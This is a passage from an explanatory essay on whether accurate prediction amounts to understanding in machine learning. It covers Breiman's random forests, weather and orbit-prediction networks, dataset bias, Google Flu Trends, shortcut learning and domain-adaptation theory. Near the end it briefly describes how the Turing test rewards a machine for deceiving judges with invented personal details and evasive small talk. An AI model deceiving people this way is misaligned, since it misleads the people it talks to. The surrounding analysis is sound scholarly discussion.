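Norvig took his title, and much of his view of the dispute, from the statistician Leo Breiman. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs, such as a patient's test results, into outputs, such as survival or death. Statisticians in what he called the data modelling culture assume a fairly simple process inside the box, such as a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, and use data to estimate the weights. Researchers in the algorithmic modelling culture treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that predicts the outputs of new cases well. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the data modelling culture and thought it had led them to questionable conclusions.

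He mainly objected that such conclusions are about the model, and will be wrong if the model resembles nature poorly. For example, a respected statistician had fitted a weighted sum to the salaries of a university's staff, using 25 facts about each person. The weight for gender was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, although nobody had shown that a weighted sum was the right model for salaries.

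Breiman also described the Rashomon effect, named after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same incident. With 30 possible input variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of them for an equation. Many of these equations may have errors within 1% of the lowest, yet use different variables and so imply different things about which ones matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. The effect is a problem both for data modellers and for anyone who wants to infer truth from accuracy, because models that disagree can be equally accurate.

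Breiman wanted information about nature as well as accurate predictions, and he thought prediction was the best way to get that information. His advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". Norvig leaves out the second step when he presents Breiman as inviting scientists to be satisfied with a function that predicts well.

Breiman illustrated this with records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Predicting survival for everyone would be wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard method based on a weighted sum, was wrong 17.4% of the time, and judging by its weights, variables 7 and 11 of the 19 seemed to matter most. When he used only those two variables, the error rose to 22.9%, which is worse than predicting survival for everyone.

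Breiman then used a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each sort patients by a series of yes-or-no questions. Each tree is built from a random sample of the patients, with a random subset of the variables available for each question, and the forest predicts the outcome that most trees predict. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. This forest's error was 12.3%. To find out which variables mattered to its predictions, he shuffled the values of one variable at a time among patients not used to build a given tree, and measured how much the error increased. Variables 12 and 17 stood out, and a forest that used either one alone had an error of only 14.3%. They were so closely correlated that either could replace the other, which explained why earlier analyses had failed to settle on one.

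Here the less understandable model provided better information. The gap between 17.4% and 12.3% amounts to only about eight patients, but the failure of variables 7 and 11 on their own is hard to dismiss. However, the forest only shows which measurements help to predict death, not whether changing them would save anyone.

The statistician David Cox made a related objection in a comment printed with the paper. He accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a purely empirical black box may be best for tasks like real-time flood forecasting, where new cases resemble the old ones. But people often want predictions for quite different conditions, such as how many cancers the United States would avoid by cutting medical X-rays by 10%. Cox thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. He connected understanding with new tasks ten years before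 Braun did, and more carefully, because he didn't say that prediction without understanding must fail.

### Why a false model can predict better

If accurate prediction were a kind of understanding, the true model of a process ought to be its best predictor. The statistician Galit Shmueli explained why it sometimes isn't. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, defined explaining as giving a causal account and predicting as estimating the outputs of new cases. She then split the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

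expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the randomness that remains even with a perfect model. Bias is the error that comes from using the wrong form of model. Variance is the error that comes from estimating the parameters from a limited sample, since another sample would have given different estimates. Someone who wants to explain a process tries to remove the bias, because a biased model misrepresents the process, but prediction only requires the sum of the three to be small, so a forecaster can accept more bias in exchange for less variance.

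Suppose that an output y really depends on two inputs, so that y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise. A model that leaves out x₂ is false, but it has one parameter fewer to estimate. Shmueli cites a general result for such cases. With one omitted input, the false model predicts better on average if

σ² > β₂²S

where σ² is the variance of the noise and S measures how much x₂ varies in the sample independently of x₁. To take some invented numbers, let σ² = 4 and β₂ = 0.1, and suppose that each observation adds about 1 to S. With 100 observations the right-hand side is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so it is better to leave x₂ out. With 1,000 observations it is 10, and the true model wins. False models therefore have the advantage when data are noisy or scarce, when the omitted effect is weak, or when the inputs are so strongly correlated that one can stand in for another.

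With enough data, the true model in this example predicts at least as well as the false one. But the better predictor is not always closer to the truth, which weakens Norvig's claim that success is evidence for a model. Success is still evidence, but it is weaker when data are scarce relative to the number of parameters. Shmueli gives Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy as one example of a wrong explanation that stayed useful to navigators.

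Shmueli nevertheless wanted scientists to predict more. She and a colleague searched 1,072 papers in two leading information systems journals and found 52 empirical papers that claimed to predict something, of which only seven did so properly. She argued that good predictions can reveal patterns that no theory had suggested and can test rival theories against each other. They also provide a benchmark, because if an explanatory model predicts much worse than the best available black box, there is probably something left to explain. On this view, explanation and prediction are separate dimensions, and every model has some of each.

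### Weather forecasts without equations

Chomsky's imaginary forecaster, who adjusts crude assumptions after each day's weather, now has real counterparts in learned models, which are neural networks trained on decades of past weather. Traditional forecasting programs, by contrast, divide the atmosphere into cells and use the equations of physics to calculate how conditions in each cell will change.

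The learned models are often better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares three leading ones, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones by scoring their predicted probabilities against what happened. Both operational learned models beat the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts by a larger margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. They also reproduced much of the relation between wind and pressure in their training data, so they had learned more than where storms usually go.

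Learned weather models have been less accurate on rare events. One of them, Pangu-Weather, predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones in 2020–2024 better overall than physics-based models did. But *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather did worse than those models on the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) also found that physics-based models outperform learned ones on record-breaking extremes.

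Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the role of training data directly in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* They trained several versions of the machine-learning model FourCastNet, including one on all the data and another on data without any cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. Both versions were about equally accurate for global weather. But the version trained without the stronger cyclones could not extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast category 5 storms accurately, even though the same equations of physics apply to both.

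The researchers also trained versions of the network without strong cyclones from a single ocean region. These versions still had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. The network could apply what it had learned in one ocean to another, but it couldn't extend what it had learned from weak storms to strong ones. Saying only that it did or didn't understand cyclones would hide this difference.

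A learned model can also forecast the weather well but be misleading about the atmosphere. In physics-based models, tiny disturbances grow very fast, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather. The title of *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) refers to this butterfly effect. In 2023 the meteorologists Selz and Craig found that such disturbances grew far too slowly in a learned model. Someone who trusted that model would wrongly conclude that forecasts have no fixed limit.

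Chomsky was therefore right that good forecasts need not bring an understanding of the weather. He was less right about what scientists care about. He thought bee scientists would be indifferent to a better prediction of the next swarm, but weather agencies value a better cyclone forecast because people use it to decide whether to evacuate. His example also assumed raw data. The networks forecast without using the equations of physics, but their standard training data are a reconstruction of past weather, which meteorologists made by combining observations with a model based on those equations.

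### Planets without gravity

Chomsky's other example was a physics department that analyses tapes instead of doing experiments. This reminded one Language Log reader of Johannes Kepler, who found his laws of planetary motion in Tycho Brahe's records of the planets' positions. Kepler's ellipses predicted the orbits very well, and Newton later explained them with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, F = Gm₁m₂/r². Norvig had used Newton's law as an example of a trained model, since physicists estimate the constant G from measurements.

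In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network would go from predicting orbits, as Kepler did, to learning Newton's laws. They simulated planets orbiting suns, with masses and starting positions chosen at random to resemble known planetary systems, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. Then they trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones. The training data contained 20 billion tokens, which were pieces of coordinates instead of words. The network predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

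The researchers then tested whether the network had also learned about gravity by training it a little further, on a small set of examples, to predict the force on the planet. A network that already worked with forces should need few examples to do this well, but its force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched these predictions, they found one that made no physical sense, and different formulas for different sets of solar systems. They concluded that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb instead of a single law.

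The general method, which they call an inductive bias probe, resembles asking several learners to fill the missing column of the handshake table. The researchers invent many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state of a system, such as the position on a game board. They train the network briefly on each and see how it extends the pattern. In the simplest version, with yes-or-no answers, they calculate two numbers:

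- the probability that the network gives the same answer to two inputs that share a state
- the probability that it gives different answers to two inputs with different states.

Both tests are needed, because a network that always output "yes" would get a perfect score on the first. In the board game Othello, networks tended to treat different positions as alike if they allowed the same next moves.

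The planetary test is limited because its simulation left out the planets' pull on each other. Each planet therefore followed an almost perfect ellipse, and ellipses could predict nearly everything in the data. Within these data, Kepler's geometry and Newton's forces are as hard to tell apart as the handshake table and the formula. A failure to find forces shows that accurate prediction didn't require them, which is Chomsky's point, but it doesn't show that such networks can't represent them.

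Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, confirmed that they can. They first traced the failure partly to how the coordinates were represented. Vafa and colleagues had cut each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training the network has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. When Liu and colleagues used a simple linear calculation to recover the true coordinates from the trained network's representations of the bins, the fit was about 0.86, where 1 would be perfect, and a circular orbit came out as fuzzy clouds. Without a good map of space, a network can't calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

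They then fed the network continuous coordinates and added noise to the training sequences, so that it would learn to cope with its own small errors. With these changes, it learned to fit ellipses to the earlier positions and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. To get Newton's forces, they also had to restrict how far back the network could look. Newton's law makes the distant past unnecessary, since over a short interval Δt the next position is approximately

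r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity and depends only on where the planet is now. A network that can look back over hundreds of positions can trace the whole ellipse. One that gets only the latest few positions has to use something like the acceleration, and Liu and colleagues found representations of the force inside it.

This reply weakens the pessimistic reading of the experiment by Vafa and colleagues, because modest changes were enough without building in the law of gravity. It also supports the view that accuracy alone doesn't lead to principles. Two networks of the same type, trained on orbits, learned to represent different things because of a design choice. Liu and colleagues knew that predicting an orbit with Newton's law requires only the recent past, and which force to search for inside the network. Researchers studying an unknown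 phenomenon would have neither advantage, although they could still compare results from short and long windows.

### Problems solved and problems understood

The same disagreement has arisen in mathematics over proofs. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They see solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

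Like Chomsky, the medallists accept that the machines succeed but deny that this success is the goal. Their case is in one way harder to make than his, because a correct proof settles a question permanently, while a model that has predicted accurately may later fail. But a proof can establish a theorem without giving people ideas they can use elsewhere. When people had to find proofs themselves, they usually had to develop such ideas along the way, so a solved problem was a good sign that somebody had understood something, and it is a less reliable sign when a machine finds the proof.

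Marcus made a similar point two months later about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A defender of the AI companies could follow Breiman and say that mathematicians should get the answer first and then try to understand why it is true. A finished proof, unlike a forecast, at least gives them every step to study. Whether they study those steps depends partly on whether the profession gives as much credit for explaining a machine's proof as it used to for finding one.

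## Did learned skills fail to carry over to new domains, and why?

Braun predicted that programs without understanding would cope badly with new tasks, but offered no experiment. In the same year, 2011, Torralba and Efros tested a mild form of transfer in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, keeping the task the same and changing only the source of the photographs. Programs that had learned to find cars or people in one collection scored between a third and a half lower on others.

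### Cars and people in six collections

The experiment grew out of a game called Name That Dataset. Computer vision researchers share datasets of labelled photographs for training and testing their programs. Torralba and Efros took 12 popular datasets and trained a support vector machine on 1,000 images from each to identify which dataset a photograph came from. The best version was right for 39% of new photographs, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

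This was surprising because the creators of most of these collections had tried to sample the visual world as widely as possible. Some collections contained more city streets and others more countryside, so Torralba and Efros repeated the game using only cropped pictures of cars from five collections. The program identified the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the car in LabelMe. Such systematic differences between a collection and the world it should represent are called dataset bias.

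A car detector might ignore all these differences, so Torralba and Efros also measured transfer directly. They trained programs on each of six collections and tested every program on all six. One task was to pick out photographs containing a car or a person, and another was to mark its location with a rectangle. The scores below are percentages for average precision, the measure that the PASCAL challenge used.

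| Task | Tested on the same collection | Tested on the others | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with cars | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% |
| Rectangles around cars | 72.4 | 44.8 | 38% |
| Photographs with people | 43.7 | 23.4 | 47% |
| Rectangles around people | 71.1 | 45.6 | 36% |

The paper prints a drop of 48% for rectangles around cars, but its own averages give 38%.

The averages combine very different results from different collections. A program that learned to recognise photographs containing cars from Caltech-101 scored 96.9 on that collection and 26.7 on the others, while one that learned from PASCAL scored 35.2 on PASCAL and 32.6 on the others. But these figures also depend on how hard each test is. Caltech-101 is easy for almost any program, and a person detector trained on PASCAL scored higher on the other collections than on PASCAL.

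A fairer comparison keeps the test photographs fixed and varies the training. On ImageNet's photographs of cars, the program trained on ImageNet scored 57.4, while the five trained on other datasets averaged 29.4. On PASCAL's photographs, the program trained on PASCAL scored 35.2, slightly below the 36.0 scored by the one trained on ImageNet. Training and testing on the same dataset was usually a big advantage, but not always.

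A good deal of the skill did carry over to unfamiliar collections, although performance fell, as the critics had predicted, and Torralba and Efros called the results "rather depressing". Only 50 of the 1,050 test photographs contained the object, so a program that ranked them at random would score about 5%. In the task with rectangles, it would score far below 1%. The programs scored 27.5% and 44.8% on unfamiliar collections, so they had learned something about cars that held outside their own collection.

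### What made the collections different

Torralba and Efros suggested several causes. People who build a collection choose certain kinds of scenes, and photographers tend to show an object in similar ways. For example, almost all the mugs in a Google image search for "mug" had the handle on the right. People also use different labels for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn".

Torralba and Efros thought the most neglected cause was the set of photographs that *don't* contain the object. A program learns what a boat is partly from pictures without boats. If those pictures rarely show water, it can do well by detecting water. To test the effect, they kept each collection's own cars in the test but took the other images from all six collections. Car detectors trained on three of the collections lost between 16% and 20% of their score because they mistook some unfamiliar images for cars.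 The detector trained on ImageNet, whose images without cars were more varied, lost nothing.

Adding training data from another dataset was an inefficient remedy. On the PASCAL test, it took about four cars from LabelMe to match the benefit of one from PASCAL. Torralba and Efros estimated that modestly improving a detector trained on PASCAL's 1,250 cars would take some 50,000 examples from LabelMe.

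Pooling collections could even make matters worse. Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, compared support vector machines for photographs with cars. Those trained on a single collection and tested on the same one had an average precision of 0.743. One trained on all four collections together averaged 0.699, although it had seen every photograph that the others had. The researchers then gave the program separate weights for what the collections share and for what is peculiar to each:

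wᵢ = w + Δᵢ

Here wᵢ are the weights for collection i, w are the weights common to all collections, and Δᵢ is a correction for that collection's bias. Training requires w to classify all the photographs reasonably well on its own, and the program uses only w on a new collection. This method raised the average to 0.709, recovering about a quarter of what pooling had lost. On collections left out of training, it beat ordinary pooling by 2.8% across five kinds of object.

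These programs all used features that people had designed. After the Toronto network won the ImageNet contest in 2012, many researchers instead used the numbers from its later layers as features, and some hoped that these would solve the problem. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, found that whether they did depended on the object. A program that had learned to recognize cars from a collection of toys scored about 25 on a collection of real cars with the older features and 93.5 with the network's. For cows, the same kind of transfer failed, and the score fell from 91.9 on the collection the program had learned from to 4.1 on the new one.

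A program trained to recognize cows in the MSRC image collection scored 13.8 when tested on another collection, PASCAL. When Tommasi and colleagues kept PASCAL's cows in the test but took the images without cows from MSRC, its score rose to 65.2. The program could rank most of the unfamiliar cows above familiar backgrounds, so its low score on PASCAL came mainly from having seen too little of what images without cows can contain.

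### The game with modern networks

Collections have since grown from thousands of photographs to hundreds of millions, partly to reduce bias. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) played Name That Dataset with three of them: YFCC, from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, from the wider web. They trained a neural network on a million images from each. It correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing. Even AlexNet, the Toronto network of 2012, reached 77.8%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

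The network was right about images it had never seen, so it had not simply memorised its examples. As a further check, Liu and He drew three artificial "collections" at random from YFCC alone. A network could memorise small samples of these perfectly, but it did no better than guessing on new images, as expected when there is no difference between the collections to find.

They also tested transfer. Their collections share no labels for cars or people, so they trained networks to recognise when two altered images came from the same original, and measured the loss, which is lower when the network does this better. On every collection, the network trained on that collection did best, though sometimes by a small margin. On DataComp, the loss was 1.772 for the network trained there, 1.787 for one trained on LAION, and 2.668 for one trained on YFCC. DataComp and LAION both draw on the same public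 archive of web pages. A network trained on a mixture of six collections, with no more images in total, did best on average.

Liu and He suspected that the network identified each image's collection from compression or colour differences too slight for people to notice, so they added noise, blurred the images and shrank them. Accuracy never fell below 68%, and they concluded that the network was using more than such low-level traces.

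Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute this. They noticed that original images are often small in DataComp and larger in CC. Before training, a program resizes all images to the same dimensions, which leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou generated 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and fed them to networks trained to identify which collection an image came from. One network assigned 808 of them to DataComp. When the researchers disturbed the traces by shrinking every image and then enlarging it, accuracy fell from about 85% to 70%.

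They then tried to measure differences in content alone. They described each image using a network trained to give similar descriptions to different crops of the same picture, then used a program to sort the descriptions into three groups without the collections' names. The groups matched the collections for only 47% of images. A simple classifier trained on the same descriptions with the collections' names got 67%. This doesn't prove that content differs more than the groups suggested, because such a classifier could also tell photographs from artificially sharpened copies with the same content.

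The critique shows that 84.7% overstates how much the content of these collections differs, but 47% may understate it. If all three collections contain people, products and landscapes in different proportions, a program will sort the images by subject, and the groups will match the collections poorly even though the difference in proportions is real. Saleknia and Sabokrou did find such differences. The correctly grouped images mostly showed people and interiors in CC, products and logos in DataComp, and outdoor scenes in YFCC. Their objection applies to the naming game, not to the older experiments with car detectors.

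The traces can matter even when a program's task has nothing to do with collections. Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024), in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, describe an experiment on a standard set of face photographs taken in a controlled setting. The experimenters cut a 20-by-20-pixel patch containing only blank background from the corner of each photograph and trained a network on the patches. The network identified the person about 88% of the time, compared with under 4% for guessing. A network that scores well on the full photographs might therefore have learned little about faces, and testing it on held-out photographs from the same set wouldn't reveal this.

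### Google Flu Trends

Outside computer vision, the best-known failure was Google Flu Trends, which used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness. It was meant to predict the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which usually came out two weeks late. In February 2013 its estimate was more than double the official one. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011 to the beginning of September 2013.

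The failure came partly from how the service was first trained. Google's engineers had compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 official data points and chosen the terms that matched best. With so many candidates, some terms will match by chance. Searches about high school basketball matched well because its season coincides with the flu season, and the engineers noticed this and removed them. The service had still learned partly to detect winter, and it missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season.

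The engineers revised the model that year, so the later overestimates need another explanation, and a likely one is that Google had changed its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as fever. Both changes could have increased flu searches even if no more people were ill. Google itself probably caused this domain shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which people use it. Nobody outside Google could confirm this, because the company never published the search terms the model used.

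Leaving the model unchanged for years was a management failure. One week's error helped predict the next week's, so regular corrections would have removed much of the problem. In a later comparison, Google's estimates had an average error of 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a forecast from the CDC's older figures. Combining those figures with Google's estimates reduced the error to 0.23.

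Google Flu Trends failed as the critics predicted, but their diagnosis doesn't fit, because the remedy was more statistics. The combined forecast contained no account of how influenza spreads or why people search for it. In *Twitter*, a short reply in *Science*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) denied that the service's problems were inherent to research with big data.

### Watson in the hospital

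IBM's Watson won at *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, and IBM soon presented cancer care as its next task. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked with IBM on a program to advise oncologists, spent about $62 million and shelved the project before doctors used the program on patients. Auditors from the University of Texas, which runs the hospital, criticised how it had awarded and paid for contracts, but did not assess whether the program gave good advice. The hospital had meanwhile switched to a new patient records system, and the program was not connected to it.

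IBM developed another product, Watson for Oncology, with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. In 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations. According to STAT, most of the training cases described invented patients, and the recommendations reflected the preferences of a few specialists at one hospital.

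Watson is weak evidence that learned skills fail to transfer, though it is often cited as an example. IBM's engineers built and trained new systems for clinical use under the same name instead of reusing the finished quiz player, so mainly the brand and the expectations carried over. The failures in the Houston project were largely in the purchasing and the product. The New York system seems to have had poor training data, and good results with invented patients would be little evidence of how well it worked for real ones. Watson was also not a pure statistical learner, and Marcus had cited it in 2012 as an example of the mixture of techniques he recommended.

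### Games with a small change

Programs that play video games allow a cleaner test, because experimenters can change one thing and keep the rest the same. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its parameters to earn more reward, such as points in a game. By 2015, a single reinforcement learning method could learn dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s, directly from the pixels. But the engineers trained a new network for each game, so each network learned to play only one.

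Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, tested whether such a skill would survive changes to Breakout, a game in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball into bricks. They trained A3C, a leading method, on the standard game and then tested it on four altered versions. One raised the paddle by a few pixels, one added a wall in the middle, one had a group of bricks that reappeared somewhere else after each hit, and one had three balls and no bricks. Some A3C programs received only the pixels, while others also received information about objects, such as which pixels belonged to the paddle.

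The researchers compared A3C with their own method, the Schema Network. It learns rules about local causes and effects, for instance that a brick of a certain colour gives a point when the ball touches it. To play, it looks for a reward that it could reach soon and works backwards to the actions that would bring it about. The average scores were:

| Altered version | A3C, pixels only | A3C with object information | Schema Network |
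|---|---|---|---|
| Higher paddle | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Moving target | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

In 2018, Marcus cited the higher paddle as an example of limited transfer. The experiment is weaker evidence for his point than the table suggests, because it includes no A3C score for the standard game, so readers can't calculate how far its score fell. A3C had also trained on only 200,000 frames and may not have played the standard version well either. Kansky and colleagues were comparing A3C with a system they had designed, at a company that was developing it.

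Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) fixed much of this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They tested programs trained on 200 million frames per game and reported scores for 17 games before and after about 30 changes. Most of the changes made a game easier or left its difficulty the same, so a drop in score after them could not be due to a harder task. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one change stopped all the cars.

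Every type of program lost a significant part of its score when the games changed, but the size of the loss varied with the design. SCoBots, programs that represent the game as a set of objects, lost only 20%, and a method called IMPALA still scored above human experts on average after the changes. The researchers also recruited 128 people, who adapted far better than the programs. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a changed version for 15 minutes each.

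In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, a program can learn to position its paddle by tracking the opponent's. The built-in opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle is nearly always level with the ball. Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still while the ball flew towards the program. This should, if anything, make the game easier, but it removes the cue that such a program uses to predict where the ball will be.

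### How a shortcut wins

Relying on the opponent's paddle is an example of what Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a shortcut in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They sort the rules a program could learn by how widely each one works. Many rules fail even on the training examples. Some fit the training examples but fail on new ones from the same source, which is overfitting. A shortcut works on both but fails on examples from other sources, where the rule the designers intended still works.

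They illustrate this with a network that learns to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. People sort the drawings by shape, but sorting them by position works equally well, and so does counting white pixels, because the stars are larger. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement but could only guess when the shapes could appear anywhere. The training images didn't determine which rule was intended, just as the handshake table doesn't determine the answer for ten justices.

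Animals, like networks, can solve a task using cues that the experimenter did not intend. Geirhos and colleagues recount an experiment in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were actually smelling the paint. Cows usually stand on grass in photographs, so a network may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did worse at new hospitals because it had partly learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from.

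In the example of the stars, several rules fit perfectly, but a learner can also pick a shortcut because it fits the training data better than the intended rule. Suppose a program has to tell cows from camels. In the training photographs, the background (grass or sand) gives the right answer 95% of the time, and the animal's shape, as far as the program can make it out, 90%. A learner that chooses between the two rules by accuracy will use the background. At a zoo where both animals stand on the same concrete, the background would be right only 50% of the time, while shape would still be right 90%.

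A learner that combined both clues would have the same problem. If the two clues make mistakes independently, they disagree in 14% of the training photographs. Only the background is right in 9.5%, and only shape is right in 4.5%. When they disagree, the background is right about twice as often, so the most accurate rule for the training photographs is to follow the background every time. The program learned that rule, so its failure at the zoo isn't due to a mistake in learning.

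### What theory promises about a new domain

The guarantee that Domingos derives covers only new cases from the same source. A bound for the case where the source changes comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a learner with plenty of labelled examples from one domain, the source, and few or none from another, the target, where people want to use it. For any classifier h that the learner could choose,

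target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

- The source error is the share of cases that h gets wrong in the domain it was trained on.
- The divergence d measures how differently the two domains look to this learner. For any two classifiers that it could choose, compare how often they disagree in the source and in the target. Half of d is the largest such difference.
- The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint model. For each classifier, add its error in the source to its error in the target, and λ is the smallest sum.

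To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint model. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, they disagree in the target at most ½d more often than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree there no more often than the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus ½d, plus λ, which is the sum of h*'s source and target errors.

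In the cow and camel example, suppose that the only available rules are background and shape. They disagree on 14% of the training photographs and 50% of the zoo photographs, so ½d is 36%. Shape is the best joint model, with an error of 10% on each set, so λ is 20%. The bound for the background rule is 5% + 36% + 20% = 61%, and its true error at the zoo is 50%. The bound for shape is 10% + 36% + 20% = 66%, although its true error there is only 10%.

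The bound is therefore correct, but it gives a better guarantee for the rule that performs worse in the new domain. Its last two terms are the same for every classifier, so it can rank two rules only by their source error, which is lower for the shortcut. The bound can show that a move to a new domain is risky, but not which of the learned rules will still work there.

Separating the terms still helps to explain the earlier failures. Torralba and Efros note that if a collection defines a car as the rear view of a racing car, no reasonable algorithm will recognise the side of a family saloon as a car. Here λ is large because no single rule works well on both collections, and better learning would not help. When a good joint rule exists, as with the cows and camels, λ is small, and the failure occurs because the learner learned a different rule.

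The divergence between two domains depends on which differences the learner's possible rules can respond to, which also explains why the naming game is a poor guide to transfer. A network can use traces of resizing to tell two collections apart with high accuracy, but those traces don't affect a car detector whose possible rules can't respond to them.

### Missing understanding or unrepresentative data?

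Braun would have said that the program fails at the zoo because it doesn't understand what a cow is. Someone who blames the data would say that the training photographs included no cows on concrete. The example allows a simple test of the second view. Suppose that a share p of the training photographs come from the zoo. The background rule is then right for 95% − 45% × p of them, while the shape rule stays at 90%. Once p exceeds one ninth, the same learner, still choosing by accuracy, chooses the shape rule and does well in both places, although only its examples have changed and it has gained no understanding.

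Several of the real failures look like this. Tommasi and colleagues greatly improved a cow classifier's score by changing the images without cows, and regular corrections would have removed much of the error in Google's flu estimate. But for this remedy to work, somebody has to know in advance which situations are missing, or wait until the program fails in them. Geirhos and colleagues add that just enlarging a collection doesn't remove shortcuts, because cows stand on grass in big collections too.

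Researchers can also change the learner instead of the data. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have used position to tell the stars from the moons. In the Atari tests, programs that represent objects lost less than most others. These results favour Marcus's view that learners need suitable structure. They also show that the structure can be modest, since ignoring position gives a network no extra information about stars.

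The critics' best argument is the comparison with people. A person who has seen cows only on grass will recognise one on a beach without any examples from beaches. Torralba and Efros similarly note that people learn to see in a limited environment and still cope well elsewhere. But people have also watched many other things move from place to place without changing into something else. Blüml and colleagues' players had practised a game for only 15 minutes, but they were 33 years old on average and had spent those years among moving objects. The programs had been trained only on the game. The comparison shows that people adapt better, but not whether this is because they understand more or because they have seen more.

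An experiment could separate the effect of understanding from the effect of evidence by giving the same evidence to learners that differ only in understanding. Kansky and colleagues came closest. Their Schema Network and one version of A3C both received information about objects, and the Schema Network, which learned causes, did much better. But the two systems also differed in how they planned and in what their designers had built in, so the result can't be credited to knowledge of causes alone.

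Supporting the claim that programs fail *because* they lack understanding also requires a way to tell whether a program understands, apart from whether it fails. If the only evidence that a network doesn't understand cows is that it misses them on beaches, then saying it lacks understanding doesn't explain why it misses them.

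## Can a test tell understanding from tricks?

Hector Levesque, of the University of Toronto, hoped that a short reading test could show whether a program understands. The test was meant to be trivial for people and impossible for a program to pass by tricks. Programs were passing it by the end of 2019, and two of its three designers later concluded that it had not measured common sense.

### Levesque's complaint about cheap tricks

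Levesque explained the reasoning behind the test in a lecture for an award he received in 2013. In *On Our Best Behaviour*, Levesque (2014) observed that programs can produce a good semblance of intelligent behaviour by using "cheap tricks" that seem to have little to do with intelligence. He thought the science of artificial intelligence should study intelligent behaviour itself, "what it depends on, and how it can be achieved", and should not settle for something that merely resembles it. He rejected both the conclusion some people might draw, that intelligence is itself a bag of tricks, and the objection some philosophers would raise, that behaviour is too weak a measure of intelligence.

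Conversation tests provide clear examples of such tricks. In Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) objects that this game encourages deception, since a machine has to invent personal details, such as its height and parents, to pass as a person. The game also rewards evasion. The 1960s program ELIZA convinced some people that they were talking to a psychiatrist, partly because a psychiatrist can say very little without seeming odd. Winning programs in the Loebner competition, a restricted version of Turing's game, filled five-minute chats with prepared jokes and small talk.

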